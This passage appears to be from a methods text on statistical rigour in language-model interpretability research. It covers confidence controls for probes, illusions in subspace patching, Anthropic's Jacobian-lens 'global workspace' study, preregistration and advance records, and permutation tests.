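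These tests are good evidence that the procedure does not produce a high score on everything. The shuffling test is too easy to pass, though, because it breaks both the link between the activations and the loss and the link between the target and confidence, which is where an artefact would come from. A linear regression removes only a straight-line relationship. If the true relationship is curved, a probe that reads only confidence can still predict part of the label, and the control in the test statistic may not remove all of that effect.

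A separate check addresses this better than any of the six. Carmichael replaced the linear control with a small neural network, which can fit curved relationships, to predict loss from confidence and activation length. GPT-2's score rose slightly to 0.319, so curvature does not explain it. Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 0.091 to −0.005, which suggests that the score remaining after the linear control was due to confidence.

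Controlling for confidence also leaves out other features of the model's output. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives its top guess a probability of 0.5. Its expected loss is 0.69 if one other token has the remaining half, but 4.15 if that half is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. A probe that detects this spread will therefore predict loss "beyond confidence", even though the researcher could read the spread directly from the output. When Carmichael also controlled for the spread, GPT-2's score fell to 0.211. In a further control, a small network predicted the loss from the final layer's activations, and 0.140 remained. Carmichael calls this remainder output-independent, though only relative to the predictors tested.

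As a stricter null for targets of this kind, the researcher could draw each "next token" at random from the model's own predicted distribution, recompute the losses and repeat the whole procedure. The activations would then contain no information about the loss beyond what is in the output, so any score that remained after the controls would measure what the controls had failed to remove. The original score of 0.140 would have to exceed that score to support the claim.

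The paper's main claim is comparative, and the definition does not entail it. Carmichael applied the same procedure to nine runs from Pythia, a suite of language models trained in nearly the same way. The three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored between 0.100 and 0.106, and the other six scored between 0.208 and 0.382. The significance test gives p = 0.036 because the 24-layer pair shows the largest gap from the rest among the 28 possible pairs of the eight model sizes. But the two lowest of eight scores always show the largest gap, so the p-value is valid only if Carmichael chose that configuration before seeing the scores. The ninth run used the same 24-layer design with deduplicated training data, and its score of 0.100 is better evidence because it could have come out differently.

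### A probe that beats its baseline without new information

Carmichael's final-layer control relies on a fitted baseline, and a probe can improve on a badly fitted baseline without adding new information. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, measured how often this happens. They studied image classifiers with routing signals, which are internal weights that determine, for example, which part of the network processes an image. Probes that use both these signals and the model's confidence often predict its mistakes better than probes that use confidence alone. From this, researchers commonly infer that routing contains information about errors that the outputs lack.

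A small example shows that this does not follow. Let the output O be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the routing signal be R = O², and let the model be right with probability 0.73 when O is −1 or 1 and 0.5 when O is 0. R adds no information to O because it is computed from O. But a logistic probe's predictions can only rise, fall or stay constant as O increases, so the best probe on O alone predicts 0.65 every time. Adding R lets the probe predict the correct probabilities, which lowers the expected loss by 0.026 nats. The gain persists with unlimited data because it follows from the probe's limited flexibility and from defining "new information" as an improvement over that probe.

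Liang and colleagues constructed an exact null by splitting 10,000 images per model in half. They fitted a logistic function on one half to predict from the model's confidence whether it would be correct, then froze the function. On the other half, they kept the real outputs and routing signals but replaced the real record of right and wrong answers with one drawn from the frozen function. These new labels depend only on confidence and chance, so routing cannot contain extra information about them, and every reported gain is false. An earlier version of the benchmark used a separate label generator for each fold of the data. A single generator fitted to other images makes independence easier to guarantee, because the rule for drawing labels cannot depend on the images under test. The two versions share random draws, so Liang and colleagues treat the comparison between them as a reanalysis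 rather than two independent replications.

Under this null, a small neural-network probe showed a routing gain in 308 of 600 evaluations, and a linear probe showed none. The squaring example cannot explain the 308 gains, since the true relationship here is logistic and the baseline could represent it exactly. The cause was the early-stopping option of a common software package, which Liang and colleagues had switched on. It keeps the version of the probe with the highest validation accuracy, although the comparison used log loss. Accuracy does not reflect how confident a prediction is, and it selected the baseline probe far too early, at epoch 18 on average instead of the 56 that log loss would have selected. The probe with routing was less affected (epoch 37 instead of 42). When Liang and colleagues used log loss to choose the stopping point from the same training runs, false gains fell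 from 50 in 120 evaluations to none. In a second implementation, replacing the routing signals with random numbers had produced 80 false gains in 120 evaluations, and the same change removed those too.

The corrected comparison has the opposite weakness, because it can miss real signals. When Liang and colleagues planted a real signal worth about 0.005 nats, it detected the signal in none of 20 attempts in either of two settings. A conditional permutation test detected the same signal in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other, and rarely gave false positives. This test reassigns routing signals among images in a way that preserves their estimated relationship to the outputs, refits the probe each time, and checks whether the real assignment does unusually well. On the real record of errors, it found repeated evidence in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and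 output measure, all in five families built on one type of network. Eight of the 12 held up under two other estimates of the relationship between routing and outputs, but routing did not also reliably beat a block of random numbers in any of them. Some routing signals may therefore contain extra information about errors, but the better probe score originally reported was not evidence that they do.

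### Subspaces chosen for their causal effect

Interventions seem to escape these problems, because they measure what happens to the model's behaviour. They do not escape if the researcher chooses the subspace by its effect on behaviour and then reports that effect as the finding. The main method of this kind is distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher starts with a hypothetical algorithm, such as "work out whether the statement is true, then answer yes or no". She then runs interchange interventions, in which the activation on a base input takes one component from a source input:

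h(patched) = h(base) + P(h(source) − h(base))

Here P projects onto a subspace of chosen rank. The researcher adjusts the subspace by gradient descent until the patched network gives the answer the algorithm would give if its truth variable were swapped. The test statistic is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

The search has a lot of freedom. A rank-three subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space has 12,279 adjustable parameters, so she needs held-out pairs of inputs to rule out overfitting. A high score on those pairs establishes that swapping this component changes the output as predicted. Whether the network ordinarily stores its truth variable there is a separate question, as a network with three hidden units can show:

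h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

This network copies its input to its output through h₃. The first unit also varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second affects the output but is zero for every input. Consider the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h₃ entirely. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped x. The patch used the difference in the first unit to change the second, and so changed the output through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Swapping h₃ alone also gives 5. Every direction (a, b, c) of length one with (a + c)(2b + c) = 1 gets a perfect score, so she cannot tell from the accuracy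 which of these infinitely many directions the network uses.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They reported it in real language models on two tasks, recalling facts and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. They also presented a successful case of subspace patching, in which earlier analysis of the network had already indicated where the feature should be. In the toy network, the illusion can be detected by removing the part of v that nothing reads. This leaves the direction (0, 1, 0), and swapping along it changes nothing because the second unit is zero for both inputs.

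Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion includes even intuitive and desirable explanations, so the method for detecting illusions could reject explanations its proponents accept. They also attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces, though they credited the paper with advancing the field. The reply weakens the diagnostic as a general verdict, but it does not make accuracy a better way to choose between h₃ and v. Much of the dispute goes away once the claim is specific. In the toy network, swapping along v makes the network behave as if x had changed, even though the network does not carry x along v to its output. The swap would have had the same result if it did.

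Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map between activations and the algorithm's variables may take any form. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can work as a lookup table. It gives each activation a code whose first part is the algorithm's variable. The researcher swaps that part, and the map translates the new code back into an activation that leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues also aligned randomly initialised language models with an algorithm for the task about the two people with 100 per cent accuracy, although these models cannot do the task.

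If the maps are unrestricted, perfect accuracy is guaranteed, so it is not evidence about the network. Restricting the maps to rotations, as distributed alignment search does, makes failure possible but assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. If that assumption is wrong, a low score may mean only that the variable is stored in some other form. Researchers therefore need to specify the family of maps as part of the hypothesis and measure the accuracy that the same search reaches on a network known to lack the algorithm.

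### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic presented a set of directions in its Claude language models that are defined by what a model is disposed to say. The full account is Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the directions to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and reason with. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same functions in Claude, without taking a position on subjective experience.

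Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation affects the model's final layer. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts and over the current and all later token positions:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, later position) / ∂h(this layer, this position)

Multiplying J by W, the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token, gives one lens vector per token. The vector for "spider" is the direction that, averaged over many contexts, most increases the model's tendency to output "spider" now or later. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so they can span the whole activation space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of weighted sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space is not a subspace in the usual sense, but any activation is still the sum of the nearest point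 in the J-space and a remainder.

To a first approximation, adding a small multiple α of a token's lens vector v to an activation raises that token's average score by α‖v‖², and no other change of the same length raises it more. This definition therefore almost guarantees that lens vectors will influence what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this influence is expected by construction. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and swapped the lens vector for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". The definition predicts the direction of the effect, though it does not fix the size in any single context.

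They recognised that such swaps cannot show that the J-space is special, because directions outside it might work equally well. So they obtained a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations on requests such as "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split this direction into its J-space component and the remainder, rescaled both to the same length and swapped each separately. They ran a similar comparison on two-step questions such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the answer depends on an intermediate concept, "spider", that the model does not output. For these, they used a difference-of-means direction for the intermediate concept. They also repeated the remainder swaps while holding the concept's lens coordinates at their original values.

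| What Gurnee and colleagues swapped | Named item: target reaches the top five answers | Two-step question: answer changes to match the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept direction's variance in the naming experiment and 10 to 15 per cent in the two-step one, so its effect is large for its size. But much of the contrast in the naming column follows from the definition. Fitting the J-space component leaves a remainder that is roughly perpendicular to the lens vectors used in the fit. If those include the vector for the concept's own token, the remainder has almost no first-order effect on that token's score, so one would expect a success rate near 5 per cent. The zero is even less informative, because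 Gurnee and colleagues held the coordinates fixed at every layer. In the last layers a token's lens coordinate is nearly the same as its output score, so fixing it there largely determines the answer.

The two-step column is much better evidence. The lens vector for "spider" is defined by its effect on saying "spider", and that definition doesn't imply that replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. The swap could still change the answer directly if the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers' vectors directly. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. The 6 per cent is also informative, because they fixed the coordinates of the unspoken concept and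 left those of the answer free.

The comparison still favours the J-space somewhat. J stretches some directions more than others, and each lens vector is a row of W multiplied by J, so lens vectors are biased towards the directions that most influence the final layer. This also affects the evidence for broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and they took this as a sign that many parts of the network read them. But J already measures some of that amplification, so part of the difference follows from how the lens vectors are defined. A fairer control would multiply random vectors by J, which would give them a similar bias towards influential directions without tying them to particular words. Extra influence could make swaps more disruptive in general, but it would not explain why the model gives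 the answer that fits the new concept.

The claim that the J-space supports flexible reasoning but not automatic processing could also have failed. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model answered questions about a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output, so that the test would not simply block its answers. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected, while accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero in the strongest version of the test.

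The claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would become circular if researchers adopted a suggestion by Gurnee and colleagues that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automatic processing. No experiment could then find an automatic task that needed the J-space. The claim is testable only if someone sorts the tasks beforehand, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. For example, they list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, and multiple-choice knowledge questions were unaffected, but performance dropped on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Failed swaps carry a similar risk. They were most common for number words, whose lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may handle small numbers outside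 the workspace, or that the lens may miss the model's real representation of them. Either could be true, but if researchers can attribute every failed swap to the lens, no failed swap can count as evidence against the workspace hypothesis.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) includes a response that Anthropic invited from the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory behind the project. They called the work a landmark and noted that reportability is "the very thing the J-space was built to capture". They were impressed that representations selected only for being reportable also served reasoning. Their main reservation about the first draft was that it had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They proposed showing the model stimuli of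 graded strength to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly.

The published paper includes a version of this test whose main measurement does not use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the two pure cases. By definition, this measure is 0 for one pure case and 1 for the other, but the definition does not fix how it changes in between. In early layers, it changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold proportion. Statistics based on the lens had put the start of the workspace at the same depth, so the boundary is probably not just an artefact of the lens. The jump is weaker evidence for the workspace itself,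 because any network that settles on one reading of an ambiguous word would show something similar.

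## Writing the hypothesis down before the probe exists

Even with fresh statements and a correctly derived baseline, a researcher can change her claim or her analysis after seeing some results. Committing to both in advance prevents this, but only if she does it early enough and writes the commitment precisely enough for a stranger to tell whether she kept it.

### How hindsight changes a test

In *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", the psychologist Norbert Kerr described researchers who present a hypothesis drawn from their results as if they had held it beforehand. The truth researcher would be doing this if she narrowed "truth" to "truth about geography" after seeing her results and did not say so. Kerr warned that the practice turns chance findings into theories that are hard to dislodge. He also warned that it hides the ideas that failed, which here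 would mean that nobody learned the probe had failed on arithmetic and animals.

Gelman and Loken argued in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that the problem can remain even when a researcher has her hypothesis from the start and runs only one analysis, if different data would have led her to run a different analysis. Suppose the activations are noise and she has test statements on two topics. She plots the scores, sees that cities look more promising than animals, and runs a single one-sided test on cities at the 5 per cent level. Her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent, because she would have tested animals if they had looked better. If she would also have accepted a probe that ranks false statements above true ones, calling it an "inverted" truth direction, the rate is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

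Medicine and psychology adopted preregistration well before machine learning did. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers judged experimental plans before the researchers had any results. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed questions that NLP researchers could answer in a registration.

### A plan for the truth probe

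Suppose the researcher starts again. She treats her earlier work as a pilot, writes new statements, and completes this plan before running any of them through the model.

| Item | What she commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim and direction | A direction fitted on statements about cities, arithmetic and animals gives true chemistry statements higher scores than false ones. |
| Model | One open-weight model, at a named revision and numerical precision. Each statement goes in alone, with no other text. |
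| Data | For fitting, 200 new statements on the three topics, half of them true. For testing, 100 chemistry pairs, each with a true and a false statement about the same substance, and no negations. |
| Exclusions | Two people check every statement against a reference work. She drops any pair they disagree on before the model processes it. She may not drop a topic. |
| Layer and position | The last token. The layer with the highest average AUROC when she fits on two topics and tests on the third, in all three combinations. The earlier layer wins a tie. |
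| Probe class and rank | Difference of means, rank one, no rescaling, refitted on all 200 statements at the chosen layer. The sign is always true minus false. |
| Unit of analysis | The chemistry pair. |
| Test statistic | The AUROC on the chemistry statements, computed once. |
| Null distribution | 10,000 recomputed AUROCs. In each, she swaps the labels within every pair with probability one half. |
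| Threshold | Supported if p < 0.01 and the AUROC is at least 0.70. Weakly supported if only p < 0.01 holds. Otherwise not supported. |
| Multiplicity | One confirmatory test. Everything else she computes on the chemistry statements is exploratory. |
| Sanity checks | If length or word frequency alone separates true from false chemistry statements with an AUROC outside 0.45 to 0.55, she rewrites the pairs before the model processes them. If the chosen layer averages below 0.65 across the fitting topics, she skips the chemistry test and reports that she could not build the probe. |
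| Prior knowledge | Her earlier probe reached 0.68 at layer 21, after she had changed the layer and token position and dropped arithmetic. She reuses none of those statements. Nobody has run the new ones through this model. |
| Departures | She logs each one with its date, its reason and what she had seen by then. If it affects the data, the probe or the statistic, the result becomes exploratory. |

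A researcher who does not yet know which layer will work can commit to a rule for choosing it. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) used such a rule. Bae gave four language models small sets of statements that refer to one another's truth in a circle. Each set in the main test had exactly one consistent solution, but the models often called the set inconsistent. To test whether the correct truth value was readable inside the models, Bae fitted a difference-of-means direction at every layer to 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements. He kept only the layers where this direction separated held-out arithmetic statements with an AUROC of at least 0.90, and used the best of them for the main measurement.

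The rule selected layer 30 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, 16 of 32 in Llama-3.2-11B, 47 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and 26 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. No single layer number or fraction of the depth would have picked all four, and the circular statements were not used to choose the layers. When Bae removed the circle but kept the solution, the correct value was readable along these directions, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85. With the circle in place, the AUROCs were at chance (0.44 to 0.51).

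The unit of analysis determines how many independent observations the researcher can claim. Bae presented each logical structure in two wordings to four models and averaged the eight differences into one number, so the main test had 56 observations instead of 448. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, counted each model's answer to each item separately. Cacioli trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children, to see whether they would share children's tendency to assume that an object has only one name. Instead, naming an object made the models more likely to repeat the name. Each of nine combinations of model size and training length had five models, and each model answered 20 items built from ten pairs of nouns. The sign test treated the 100 answers for each combination as independent, so a unanimous result gave p = 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Counting only the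 ten noun pairs would give 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The unanimous combinations pass either way, but the choice could matter for the weakest combination, where 85 of the 100 answers agreed.

Unlike in her first study, the truth researcher does not need to refit the probe to build her null distribution. She finishes the probe before she uses any chemistry labels, so swapping those labels accounts for every step that could have depended on them.

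### Trying out the decision rule

A precise plan can still be a poor test. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) call an experiment preregistered if they fixed and recorded its predictions, settings and decision rules before running it. They studied how similarly different models arrange the same inputs, partly by measuring how often an input has the same nearest neighbours in two models. They planned to test a formula for this overlap on new data, which required an estimate of how the two models' distances are related. They first tried the candidate estimators on synthetic data, and every one failed a check against two simple baselines. They therefore did not run the test and reported most of the overlaps as plain measurements. If they had used the least bad estimator anyway, they could have credited a success to the formula and blamed a failure on the estimator.

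Shi and colleagues also used synthetic data to expose a weakness in a rule for classing the overlap as rising, flat or falling as the number of inputs grows. The rule classed an artificial rising case as flat, so they left the prediction about rising cases untested. Another rule was meant to decide whether two models' spanning trees (the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs) agree mainly because the models share nearest neighbours. The answer was yes, but they acknowledge that two of the rule's conditions hold almost automatically. Nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared, but they already made up about 85 per cent of each tree. Committing to the rule beforehand did not make the result more informative.

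Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, committed to a criterion that a correct theory would have failed. The paper studied groups of 32 language-model agents that exchange messages about a factual claim. Fukushima used measurements on single agents to predict that groups could no longer reach a wrong consensus once agents read fewer than about 6.4 of their 31 possible sources on average. The criterion was that, among runs starting with at most a quarter of the agents correct, the share ending in wrong consensus would fall below 20 per cent close to that point. The share fell only from 98 to 75 per cent over the whole range tested, so the prediction failed.

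Fukushima then simulated the theory for eight rounds, the length of the experiment. In the simulation, wrong consensus fell below 20 per cent only when agents read considerably fewer messages than the prediction required, because the prediction described what happens after unlimited time. Fukushima could have found this problem before committing to the prediction, since the simulation needs only the single-agent measurements. But the criterion was not the main reason for the failure, because when agents read the fewest messages, even the simulation predicted wrong consensus in only 0.1 per cent of runs, compared with the 75 per cent observed. Each claim's wording biases an agent before it reads any messages, and Fukushima had taken the size of this bias from a different set of claims.

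The truth researcher can test her own rule in the same way. With 100 true and 100 false statements, chance AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so p < 0.01 requires an AUROC of roughly 0.60. A probe whose true AUROC is exactly 0.70 would miss her 0.70 threshold about half the time. She should know this before she commits to the threshold, however she chose it.

### Why the plan comes before the probe

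The researcher first runs a pilot, writes the plan, and makes a dated record of it. Next, the researcher collects activations for the fitting statements, fits the probe, and makes a dated record of the finished probe. The researcher then collects the chemistry activations and reaches a verdict. If the researcher wrote the plan only after fitting the probe, just before the chemistry test, the p-value would still be valid, since nothing in the probe depends on chemistry statements.

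By then, however, she knows how the probe behaves and can shape the claim around it. If it does well on cities and badly on arithmetic, she can redefine her target as "truth about physical things" and pick chemistry over algebra as the test topic. If she built probes for truth, certainty and approval and kept the one that worked best, her paper may never mention the other two. If she built a subspace, she can calculate what it must contain and set a threshold it will pass. In each case the test is sound for the claim as she wrote it, but she chose the claim after seeing the probe's results. If she writes her plan before building the probe, she also commits to reporting the failure if she can't build one.

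She records the finished probe separately, storing the direction, the offset and the chosen layer before the model processes any chemistry statement, so that she cannot adjust them afterwards. Xu and Chen (2026) did the equivalent in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, which reports four studies of harnesses, the prompts, settings and answer-reading rules that surround a fixed model. An automatic search wrote new prompts using one part of the data, much as fitting produces a probe. They committed a record of the selected prompts before making any calls on the test data.

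### Pilots and prior knowledge

A pilot can inform almost anything in the plan, including the hypothesis, as long as its data do not reappear in the test. Bae's main hypothesis came from a pilot in which the models called circular sets inconsistent in 10 of 16 responses, compared with 3 of 16 after Bae removed the circle. The earlier protocol had named two quite different primary outcomes, and Bae replaced both after the pilot. Bae discloses this and describes the study as confirming an effect found during development, "not a preregistration that predates all data". The main test used 56 other sets from a collection Bae had fixed before noticing the effect, so Bae could not have written them to favour the hypothesis. The difference shrank from 44 percentage points in the pilot to 31 in the main test. Some shrinkage is expected when a researcher pursues the most striking result of a small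 pilot.

Xu and Chen disclose that their pilot, on 700 separate items, had already shown the likely direction of the results for two hypotheses. They also twice changed which comparisons counted as primary for one of these hypotheses before fixing the plan. The confirmations on new items are still evidence, but the predictions were less risky than the plan alone would suggest.

Besides what she learns from her own pilot, a researcher may have read about probes on the same statements, since models and datasets are often public. She can disclose this by giving each planned comparison its own status. Xu and Chen wrote their third plan knowing the results of the first two studies, and they say that they had already seen the pattern it tested. They marked 20 of its 40 comparisons as confirmatory, 10 as descriptive and 10 as exploratory. On one benchmark, the gain from switching off the model's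 reasoning was only descriptive, because the earlier studies had already shown it. Comparisons on that benchmark with prompts from a new search were confirmatory, because nobody had run those prompts. Xu and Chen ran a benchmark of forecasting questions as exploratory because it had 977 test items and their rule required 1,000.

### What each form of record proves

Researchers often store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, along with the plan. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with SHA-256, the usual method, nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. The hash therefore identifies the file's exact contents, but it doesn't show when the file was written.

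| Form of record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local file with a hash | The file matches the hash. | The date, because the researcher controls the file, the hash and the clock. |
| Commit in a version-control repository | The contents and their place in a sequence of changes. | The date, because the researcher's computer supplies it. The researcher can also rewrite the sequence, unless someone else holds a copy. |
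| Write-once store | The upload time by the provider's clock, and that the file has not changed since. | Whether other plans exist, if the store is private. |
| Outside timestamp on the hash | The file existed by a date that an independent service certifies. | Whether the researcher stamped several plans and revealed one. |
| Public registry | The date and the contents, for anyone who looks. | Whether the researcher had already seen results. |
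| Public registry with embargo | The date at once, and the contents when the embargo ends. | The same, and until the embargo ends outsiders cannot compare the paper with the plan. |

An outside timestamp keeps the plan secret, but this also lets a researcher hide alternative plans. A researcher with five yes-or-no predictions could stamp 32 plans, one for each combination of answers, and later reveal only the one that came true. A public registry makes this much harder because anyone could find the other 31.

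Fukushima uses "pre-registered" for local files whose timestamps and hashes are kept in the project repository, and says that they are not a third-party registry. No outside party can vouch for the dates, so the files are advance commitments rather than preregistrations. The three entries are dated 23, 25 and 27 August 2026. The first is the easiest to believe because it contains the prediction that failed, and nobody gains by backdating a wrong prediction. The other two require more trust in the author. One of them contains a prediction of what would happen if the groups followed what a claim asserts, whether or not the claim is true, and the results matched it.

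Bae used a private store that dates and keeps every version of a file, and published a timeline of the study with times given to the second. The entries are not equally strong evidence. The upload times come from the store, but the times of the models' responses come from the response files, and the times of the analyses come from file dates on Bae's own machine. Xu and Chen identified their third plan by a commit and a hash, and registered their fourth on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Cacioli also registered a plan there, after a pilot and before training any of the 45 models, and archived the training and evaluation scripts with it.

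No record can show that the researcher had not already looked at the results. This matters more for probes than for experiments on people, because a full trial run can be very quick. Only nine minutes separate Bae's final plan from the first model response. Cacioli trained all 45 models in about 31 hours on one graphics card, so a researcher could train a similar set in secret before registering. A stronger safeguard is to test on something that does not exist yet when the plan is written. Xu and Chen cite a study by Thomas and colleagues that used the first eligible model released after its plan, and they concede that this standard is stricter than their own.

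### Plans in stages and departures from them

Bae wrote the plan in three documents. The first two, completed before any model responded, set out how to run the experiment and test the models' answers. The third, which covered the activations, came about two hours later. By then Bae had seen how Gemma answered, and Gemma's activations had been stored for more than an hour and a half. According to the timeline, nobody read them until the third document had been stored, but outsiders could not verify that.

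The main internal result does not depend on this. On average over the four models, scores for the sets without a circle leaned 0.31 standard deviations further towards the correct answer than scores for the circular sets. Gemma had by far the largest difference, at 0.67. Without Gemma the average falls to 0.19, but the difference is significant in each of the other three models. Bae also reports that the other three internal predictions in the third document failed.

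Other departures were smaller. None of the documents provided for interim analyses, but Bae ran several, the first about a minute after Gemma finished. Stopping early on a good result would have been a serious problem, but Bae generated and kept every planned response. In a planned check, running prompts one at a time instead of in batches reproduced only 41 of 64 answers. Bae then wrote a separate plan for a larger check and labelled it post hoc. The larger check reproduced 175 of 256 answers, and the difference between circular and non-circular sets was 30 points, compared with 27 for the same sets in batches.

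Xu and Chen decided in advance that they could depart from their plan without a new registration only if the change left the requests, the reading and scoring of answers, and the order of calls untouched. They also had to log each such change and repeat a dry run. They report two exceptions, waiving a stopping rule once and settling an ambiguous decision rule after seeing the outputs. One reading of the decision rule classed a result as "fails" and the other classed it as "inconclusive". They used the more general wording and gave the totals under both readings.

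They were stricter with their fourth study. They had planned to commit hashes of the exact prompts before the first call on the replication data, but did not, so they downgraded all of the study's results to descriptive even though it was on a public registry. Without the hashes, they could not show that the prompts were the planned ones, though the estimates are no less accurate.

Cacioli was more lenient with a registered hypothesis about how often a model's preference for a noun grows with each repetition of its name. The hypothesis required more than half of the observations to show growth at every step in each of the nine combinations of model size and training length. Eight combinations passed, and the ninth reached 12 of 25 (48 per cent). Cacioli calls the hypothesis "partially confirmed", but it failed by the registered criterion, even though the upward trend was significant in all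 nine combinations.

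## Choosing the test statistic and its null distribution

A probe's score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same procedure produces when the property is absent. An AUROC of 0.60 is weak evidence if shuffled labels often give 0.62, and strong evidence if they never give more than 0.55. The chemistry test needs only one recomputed AUROC per shuffle, but many probing studies use the same labels to fit the probe, tune its settings and choose its layer. Each of these steps can raise the score obtained by chance, so computing the null distribution requires repeating all of them for every shuffle.

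### The permutation test

A permutation test builds such a null distribution from the researcher's own data:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels, including any tuning and choice of layer, and record the test statistic T.
2. Shuffle the labels among the statements and leave the activations alone.
3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels and record the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m shuffled results.
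5. Count the shuffled results that are at least as large as T, and call this number b.
6. Compute p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The added ones count the real run. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one of m + 1 equally likely labellings, so T is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 results. The chance that p ≤ 0.05 is then at most 5 per cent. Without the added ones, p would be zero whenever no shuffled run reached T, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

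If the permutation loop omits a step of the analysis, the null distribution is too narrow. For example, if a researcher uses the real labels to pick the best of 20 layers and then shuffles the labels at that layer only, she compares a best-of-20 result with results from a single layer.

The smallest p-value that m shuffles can give is 1/(m + 1). With 200 shuffles this is about 0.005, however strong the signal, which becomes a problem when she tests many layers separately. A Bonferroni correction over 32 layers at the 5 per cent level requires p ≤ 0.05/32, or 0.00156, so she needs at least 639 shuffles. With only 639, a layer fails if a single shuffled result reaches T, so several thousand would be more sensible. Jalal-Kamali's study of clarifying questions used 200 shuffles at each of 20 layers, so no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction, which would have required at least 399.

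The estimate of p also varies from one set of shuffles to the next. If the true value is 0.05, the standard error of the estimate is 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.002 with 10,000. The researcher should therefore fix the number of shuffles and the random seed in advance, so that she can't rerun a borderline test until it passes.

She can avoid the Bonferroni correction by testing only the best layer. In each shuffle, she uses the same shuffled labels at every layer and records the highest AUROC. She then compares the highest real AUROC with these maxima. Because this is a single test, 200 shuffles are plenty.

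### Which labels can change places

Shuffling is valid only among labels that could have been exchanged if the property were absent. Suppose half the statements are about cities, of which 80 per cent are true, and half are about arithmetic, of which 20 per cent are true. A probe that detects only the topic, and scores every city statement above every arithmetic one, has an AUROC of 0.80. If the researcher shuffles all the labels together, the null results centre on 0.5, so the topic detector looks like a truth detector. If she shuffles within each topic, each topic keeps its share of true statements, and the topic detector scores 0.80 in the shuffled runs too.

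Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, shuffled within groups for a similar reason. They probed Boltz-1, a network that predicts the joint structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, to see which of a protein's amino-acid residues line a binding pocket. Only about one residue in 15 does, so a probe that always answered "no" would be 93 per cent accurate. They scored their probes by the area under the precision-recall curve rather than by accuracy. Random guessing gets a score on this measure about equal to the share of pocket residues.

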